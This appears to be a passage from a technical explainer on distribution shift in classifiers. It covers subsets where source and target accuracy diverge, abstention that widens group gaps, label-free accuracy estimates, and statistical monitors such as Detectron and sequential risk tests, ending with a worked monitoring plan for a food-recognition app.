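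Suppose a cue helps on half the target comments and misleads on the other half. One model scores 90% on the first half and 80% on the second, for an average of 85%. A second model, which relies more on the cue, scores 98% and 76%, for an average of 87%. The second model has a higher average but makes more mistakes on the comments where the cue misleads.

Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches a standard target set for examples of this kind:

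1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data. Record each model's source accuracy and which target examples it labels correctly.
2. Give every target example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between source accuracy and weighted target accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near a chosen subset size.
3. Measure the correlation on the selected examples using models that played no part in the selection.

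For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Target data | Examples selected | Share of target set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
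| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs from another collection | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

CivilComments gives the strongest result. Among the 710 language models trained for it, those with higher source accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the full target set, but on nearly half of that set the relationship was almost perfectly reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlations, but the rank correlation is positive for the fifth hospital and the sketches, so the evidence of a reversal in those two cases is weak.

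The selected comments were not simply the hardest ones. When Salaudeen and colleagues took the 25,000 comments that models most often got wrong, the correlation was still 0.98, the same as for a random 25,000. On the image datasets, they also selected the examples farthest from the source data, and the correlation was often positive, so a detector based on distance would probably miss these subsets.

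OODSelect deliberately searches for a reversal, which requires the target labels. It shows that a target set contains such examples, but not that a particular deployment will receive many of them. A negative correlation also does not mean that accuracy is low. On the tumour slides, every model did better than chance on the selected patches. The subsets can also be hard to describe. For the chest X-rays, a category of pleural conditions was only modestly more common in the selected images (68%) than in the full set (61%).

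The pattern can even appear while a single model trains. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten tumour classifiers for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every classifier, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The trend disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions of the classifiers together, much as earlier studies had done. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets.

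Accuracy on the line still describes many averages fairly well, but it doesn't show that the most accurate model on source data is best for every group. A team choosing between toxicity classifiers needs labelled comments from each group it cares about, and a random sample may contain too few of them.

### Abstention can widen the gap

Selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains when it is unsure and a moderator could read those comments instead, may not help the failing groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested it on five datasets with known spurious cues. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group often rose little or fell.

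On CivilComments, with comments grouped by toxicity and mention of Christianity, accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which gender is a cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy fell steadily. On MultiNLI (MNLI), answering only the half of the inputs on which the classifier was most confident raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

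Jones and colleagues explain this through the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as

½ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the chosen label. A system with threshold τ gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong answer when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. They prove that if the margins have a symmetric distribution of a common type, which includes the normal distribution, abstaining more always helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and always hurts one that starts below.

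The table applies this to three groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first two groups start with the average and worst-group accuracies from WILDS. The threshold is τ = 1, so the system abstains when p is below 88%.

| Accuracy with no abstention | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 92.2% | 67.1% | 98.8% |
| 56.0% | 32.3% | 61.2% |
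| 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

The average clearly improves, but in the second group the classifier withholds two-thirds of its decisions and is still wrong on 39% of the rest.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a reference that makes the same number of right and wrong predictions overall but abstains without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real systems. In medicine, this could affect the patients who most need the classifier. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube to detect the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom are undiagnosed.

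Arora, Huang and He suggest that a system could detect comments that mention an identity and change its behaviour, though they warn that somebody could use the same method to discriminate. If the system abstains on all these comments and holds them for review, people who discuss their religion have to wait while others see their comments published immediately. At c = 0.2, review would still give a lower total loss than accepting a 44% error rate, because the cost model adds up losses regardless of who bears them.

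The system can't restrict review to the worst group either, because that group is defined partly by the true label, which the system doesn't know. It would also have to hold correctly classified comments about the same identity for review.

### Spurious cues also weaken detectors

CivilComments contains few unfamiliar inputs for an out-of-distribution detector to flag, because comments from every group appear in the training data. When inputs do come from new classes, a spurious cue can cause the detector to miss them.

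Ming, Yin and Li, in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds shown against water or land. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then showed the classifier scenes of water and land without either kind of bird. They used a detector based on the energy score, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. It wrongly accepted 59.9% of the scenes when the training backgrounds gave no clue to the bird, and 74.4% when they matched the bird 90% of the time. The share of house-number images it accepted rose from 15.3% to 43.9%. Results varied a lot between the four runs, but detection became worse on all four test sets.

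The classifier labelled an average of 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, so the background alone was usually enough to determine the label. The Mahalanobis detector helped mainly with unrelated images. With a 70% match in training, it accepted 0.8% of them, while softmax accepted 47.5%. It still accepted 69.4% of the empty scenes, compared with 74.7% for softmax.

These experiments used images. If text classifiers behave similarly, an advert that names a religion could receive a confident "toxic" label, and a detector based on that confidence would accept it.

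### Retraining with or without group labels

Adapting on unlabelled comments could make the classifier rely more on identity terms, because a method that trains on predicted labels would also learn the classifier's mistakes about those terms. Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways of adapting on unlabelled comments, using enough extra comments to make the dataset 4.5 times as large, and found neither clear harm nor clear benefit.

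| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| CORAL | – | 65.6 |
| IRM | – | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | – | 70.0 |
| Balanced classes | 89.8 | 66.6 |
| Pseudo-Label, with unlabelled comments | 90.3 | 66.9 |
| Continued pretraining on unlabelled comments | 89.4 | 65.7 |
| True labels for the extra comments | 89.9 | 69.4 |

The first four rows come from Koh and colleagues and the rest from Sagawa and colleagues, so comparisons between the two sets are approximate. The two methods that use unlabelled comments differ from balanced classes by less than the variation between runs. Those comments weren't drawn specifically from the failing groups, so the experiment doesn't test adaptation to those groups alone.

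Even using true labels for all the extra comments raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.8 points over balancing the classes. Adding data with the same association between identity and toxicity does little to reduce the classifier's reliance on that association.

Changing the weight of the existing comments did more. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training seems to have raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the average by about 2. Group DRO uses the group labels directly. Instead of minimising the average loss, it minimises

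max over groups g of the average loss in g,

so a cue that helps most comments but harms one group is no longer a good bargain. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to the fact that their versions also showed the model more comments from small groups.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that Fish, a method that favours updates helping several groups at once, beat the best earlier method by 4% on worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training.

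Group labels also make abstention fairer. When Jones and colleagues applied selective prediction to models trained with group DRO, accuracy on the worst group rose consistently as the models abstained more. Group DRO uses the labels only during training, so the deployed system doesn't have to identify who or what a comment mentions. But people must first choose the groups and annotate thousands of comments, and the method doesn't protect a group that nobody thought to label.

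Retraining also can't close every gap in accuracy between groups. Koh and colleagues studied models that predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. Accuracy differed widely by race and location, but models trained specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did no better on them. The researchers suspect that biased policing made the data for those groups noisier. Since retraining didn't help, a team would need better data or a different way of making the decision.

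## Checking that accuracy has held when labels are scarce

Whether to keep the classifier, adapt it or have it abstain depends on its accuracy on the target, which a deployed system doesn't record. The food app records which dish it named for each photograph, but not whether the name was right. The team can label some of the photographs, or estimate accuracy from unlabelled ones by making an assumption about the shift.

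### How many labels an audit needs

Labelling a random sample works for any kind of shift. If the classifier's true accuracy is p and the team labels n photographs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of p = 0.92 measured on n = 500 labelled examples, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.0121. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the measured accuracy could be off by about 2.4 percentage points either way.

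| Labels | Margin at 92% accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.3 |
| 500 | ±2.4 |
| 1,000 | ±1.7 |
| 3,000 | ±1.0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 |

An audit of 500 photographs can therefore easily miss a two-point drop in accuracy. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. It then concludes that accuracy has fallen below 92% only if accuracy in the sample is below about 90%. If true accuracy has fallen to 90%, about half of all samples will still be above that threshold. To catch the drop four times out of five, the team would need about 1,220 labels.

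Some decisions need far fewer labels. With c = 0.2, rejecting every dim photograph is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 20%. If the classifier gets 8 of 100 labelled dim photographs wrong, the true rate is very unlikely to be above 20%. Deciding whether to adapt requires a more precise estimate. In the earlier example, adaptation added a fixed loss of 600 errors over 50,000 photographs, so it has to lower the error rate by at least 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

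The team can measure that gain more precisely by running both versions of the classifier on the same labelled photographs. If the adapted version corrects 20 of 500 answers and makes 10 correct answers wrong, the gain is 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Testing each version on a separate set of 500 photographs would give a margin of 3.2 points.

The sample has to be random, because the classifier may be wrong more often on photographs that users complain about or a detector flags than on the rest. As with the toxic comments, checking accuracy on a small group requires extra labels from that group.

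### Two estimates that use no labels

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. It uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. If the food classifier is 92% accurate on the source and 92% of source photographs have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 87% of the dim photographs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 87%.

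This works if the share of inputs above the threshold still matches accuracy after the shift. It fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, as on the HANS sentences, or gives high confidence to inputs from new classes.

Agreement methods compare several models instead. Two models can agree or disagree about an unlabelled photograph, so a team can measure their agreement rate on both source and target. When models follow the "accuracy on the line" pattern, their source and target accuracies often form a nearly straight line after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The agreement rates of pairs of models then often lie on nearly the same line. A method called ALine fits the line to the agreement rates and uses it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy:

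Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source photographs and 84% of target photographs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 91%. The line through these points has a = 0.95 and b = −0.23. A classifier with 92% accuracy on the source would have an estimated accuracy of 86.7% on the target. In practice, a team would use many more pairs.

The estimate depends on the two lines matching. If all the models have learned the same shortcut, they will agree on wrong answers and the estimate will be too high. Every label-free estimate needs some assumption of this kind, because identical inputs can have different correct labels, as Jhawar and Wang showed with their two worlds.

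### Where label-free estimates work

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. They called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
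| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3 of 9 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 of 9 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
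| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. On average, 6 methods were effective on each of the four corruption datasets, and 3.2 on each of the other 25. But the pattern has exceptions, since only two methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, which is synthetic, and nine were effective on NICO++, which is natural.

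NICO++ and Waterbirds both involve changes of background, but they gave opposite results. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change in NICO++ mostly affects the inputs, not their relation to the labels. In Waterbirds, the background misleads the classifier on the worst group, where it can be confidently wrong. They also tested five methods on separate categories of PACS, which lack such a strong misleading cue, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A team therefore has more reason to trust a label-free estimate if its classifier doesn't rely on the background, but that is hard to establish without labels.

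These correlations show whether a method ranks models correctly, but an operator with one classifier needs to know its accuracy. A method that overestimated every model by ten points would still have a perfect correlation. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured the errors in the accuracy estimates. For unadapted models, ATC was off by an average of 8.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 14.9 on the tumour slides. Five hundred labels would usually give a much closer estimate on either dataset.

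### Detectron: can another classifier disagree?

A team may only need to know whether a shift is harmful, not the exact accuracy. Ordinary drift tests don't show this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on the inputs alone don't measure performance. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, gives the example of blacking out the corners of MNIST images, which leaves a simple network almost 100% accurate, probably because the digits are in the middle.

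Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) propose a test called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. If a second classifier can fit the training data as well as the first but contradict it on the new inputs, the training data don't determine how to label those inputs, so the first classifier's answers have little support.

The test works as follows:

1. Collect n unlabelled target inputs, for example 50.
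2. Train a copy of the classifier to stay correct on the training data but to disagree with the original on the new inputs. Each new input has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than one training example.
3. Remove the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Repeat for up to five copies. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which at least one copy disagreed.
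4. Run the same procedure 100 times on unseen source inputs, which a team can do before deployment. Set the threshold so that only 5% of these runs exceed it.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the target inputs exceeds the threshold.

The table shows the share of trials in which Detectron raised an alarm. This version of Detectron measures the copies' uncertainty instead of counting disagreements. The last column shows the best result among the other methods tested.

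| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Best other method, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 35% | 56% | 92% | 33% |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Heart disease records, new hospitals | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% |

Detectron almost always detected the shift to the new hospital from ten unlabelled tumour patches, which is better than a team could do by counting errors in ten labelled ones. If the classifier is 93% accurate at the training hospitals, an alarm set at three or more errors in ten patches would go off by chance about 3% of the time. At the 70.3% accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured at the new hospital, the same alarm would go off only about 61% of the time. Detectron therefore seems to respond to how different the patches look as well as to how often the classifier is wrong.

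The 5% false-alarm rate applies to inputs from the source, not to harmless shifts, and accuracy fell in all three of these tests, so they don't measure how often the method raises an alarm when a classifier generalises well. Ginsberg also shows that the result depends on how flexible the classifier is. In a toy problem with a quadratic boundary, quadratic classifiers could disagree only about distant inputs, while more flexible ones could also disagree about nearby inputs. A large network might therefore trigger alarms on a shift it handles well.

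*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also criticises earlier monitors for offering no guarantee against alarms on harmless shifts. It proposes D3M, another method that uses disagreement, and proves that D3M resists such alarms under certain assumptions about the shift.

### An alarm that counts errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, measure harm directly. Their test needs labels for some target inputs, though these can arrive late. For a classifier's error rate, it has four steps:

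1. Use labelled source data to calculate an upper bound U on the source error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 points.
3. As target labels arrive, update a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the average error rate never exceeds the source rate by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the team chooses. This holds no matter how often the team checks or how the inputs change, provided the inputs are independent of one another.

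Ordinary confidence intervals don't limit the overall chance of a false alarm across repeated checks. If a team runs a separate test each month with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which makes them wider than ordinary intervals.

They tested the method on a network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one corruption, shifting the digit's position, consistently triggered an alarm, although it looks harmless to a person. In another test, a CIFAR-10 system returned a set of possible labels for each image, and the tolerance was a 5-point rise in how often the set omitted the correct label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm. Unlike Detectron's results, these include visible shifts that usually didn't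 trigger the alarm.

The method is much less sensitive to small drops in accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 source examples left U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a similar margin, a food classifier with an 8% error rate and a tolerance of 5 points would trigger an alarm only once L passed 15.5%. Even if the true error rate rose to 20%, an ordinary one-time bound would need about 210 labels to exceed 15.5%, and the method's wider bounds would need more.

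Averaging the error rate over the whole period since deployment can also delay an alarm. Suppose the error rate is 8% for ten months and then jumps to 30%. The average would take another twelve months to reach 20%, even with unlimited labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to reduce this delay by repeatedly starting new tests and raising an alarm when any of them does. This removes the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. If the team starts one test a month with δ = 5%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months.

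A team can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit. For the food app, that limit could be c, or 20%.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Test-time adaptation makes monitoring harder because the model that the team audited last week may no longer be the one in use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to changing models and remove the need for target labels. They call an input uncertain if the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and estimate that

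error rate ≥ (share of target inputs that are uncertain) − (share of source inputs that are uncertain but correctly labelled).

If the classifier is uncertain about 30% of target inputs, and was uncertain but correct on 6% of source inputs, its error rate on the target data is at least 24%. The alarm also allows for sampling error. The system chooses the threshold using 1,000 labelled source examples and recalculates it after each update, because methods such as Tent raise the model's confidence.

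The bound holds only if the share of target inputs that are uncertain but correctly labelled is no larger than the same share on the source plus the share of target inputs that are confidently mislabelled. A harmless shift can break this condition. For example, dim light might lower the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy, so that 20% of target photographs are uncertain and correctly labelled, 5% are uncertain and mislabelled, and 3% are confidently mislabelled. If 6% of source photographs are uncertain and correctly labelled, the formula gives an error rate of at least 25 − 6 = 19%, while the true rate is 8%.

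Even so, the monitor did well in their tests of four adaptation methods, with a tolerance of 5 points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on satellite images whose error rate rose gradually but remained acceptable. It raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely noisy ImageNet images and detected the loss of accuracy on school portraits from later years.

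The monitor also detected a model that adaptation had ruined. Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images until the model gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off soon afterwards. But for methods that adapt only the final layer, confidence worked poorly, and each image's distance from a typical example of its class worked better. Checking whether the bound's condition holds still requires target labels.

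Adaptation can also make agreement a better guide to accuracy. On the tumour slides, Kim and colleagues found that source accuracy explained at most a third of the variation in target accuracy between models before adaptation, and 97% after adaptation with Tent. The fit between source and target agreement rates improved to the same level. The table shows the average error of each estimate, in percentage points.

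| Target data | ALine, unadapted | ALine, after Tent | ATC, unadapted | ATC, after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.9 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Tumour slides | 13.5 | 2.3 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Kim and colleagues explain the improvement with a model of two normally distributed classes. If a shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and every standard deviation by γ, without changing any directions, it multiplies the probit of each linear classifier's accuracy by α/γ, so all the classifiers lie on one line. With α/γ = 0.75, for example, 92% accuracy on the source becomes 85.4% on the target. In networks tested on noisy CIFAR-10 images, Tent made the directions of the class means almost identical in source and target, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.69 to 0.99.

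Adapted models can follow the line closely even if adaptation hasn't helped. On one type of ImageNet-C noise, they did so but were about 40 points less accurate than on the source. ALine's estimates for the tumour slides were off by 2.3 points after adaptation but 13.5 points before it, so the estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether to adapt. The method also needs several models and some source data, though Kim and colleagues found that 5% of the source data worked nearly as well as all of it.

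### A monitoring plan for the food app

Suppose the food app expects 50,000 dim photographs. As before, its classifier is 92% accurate on the source, an abstention counts as 0.2 errors, and adaptation adds a fixed loss of 600 errors. The team prepares an adapted version and, before releasing it, labels 500 random dim photographs, with "none of these" as an option. It then runs the original and adapted versions on them. If labelling a photograph takes as much effort as reviewing one, the audit counts as 100 errors. The team keeps these labels out of the adapted version's training, because otherwise its results would look too good.

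| Result on the 500 photographs | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 errors, unrelated to confidence; the adapted version corrects 16 answers and spoils 12 | Error rate 5.6% to 10.4%; estimated gain of 0.8 points, below the 1.2 needed | Keep |
| 40 errors, unrelated to confidence; the adapted version corrects 24 answers and spoils 6 | Gain of 1.5 to 5.7 points, above the 1.2 needed | Adapt |
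| 40 errors, 31 of them among the 50 least confident answers; the adapted version is no better | Error rate of 62% in that tenth and 2% elsewhere | Abstain on the least confident tenth |
| 140 errors, unrelated to confidence; the adapted version is no better | Error rate 24% to 32%, above the 20% limit | Abstain on all dim photographs |
| 50 photographs of new dishes, and 8% errors on the rest | About 10% of photographs have no right label on the list | Abstain on photographs that a detector flags, if it catches enough new dishes |

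In the "Keep" row, the gain could be from −1.3 to 2.9 points, so adaptation might still be worthwhile. But at the estimated gain of 0.8 points, adaptation would prevent 400 errors and add a loss of 600, so the team keeps the original classifier unless it can label more photographs cheaply. In the row where errors cluster among the least confident answers, the team should choose a confidence threshold and check it, unchanged, on the next sample, because a threshold looks better than it really is on the sample used to choose it.

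After the audit, the team labels 50 random photographs a week and tracks the error rate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. It sets the limit at 20% and starts a new test each month. Every ten weeks, it has another 500 labels and can go through the table again. If it releases the adapted version, it can check each update on recent labelled photographs, as long as the model hasn't trained on them.

Detectron or a sudden fall in confidence can give an earlier warning, but a harmless change could trigger either one, so the team should label another 100 photographs straight away. If the classifier gets about 8% of them wrong, the team keeps it and records a false alarm. If it gets about 30% wrong, the margin of error is 9 points, so the true error rate is probably above 20%. The team then sends dim photographs to reviewers while it tests whether adaptation can bring the error rate down.
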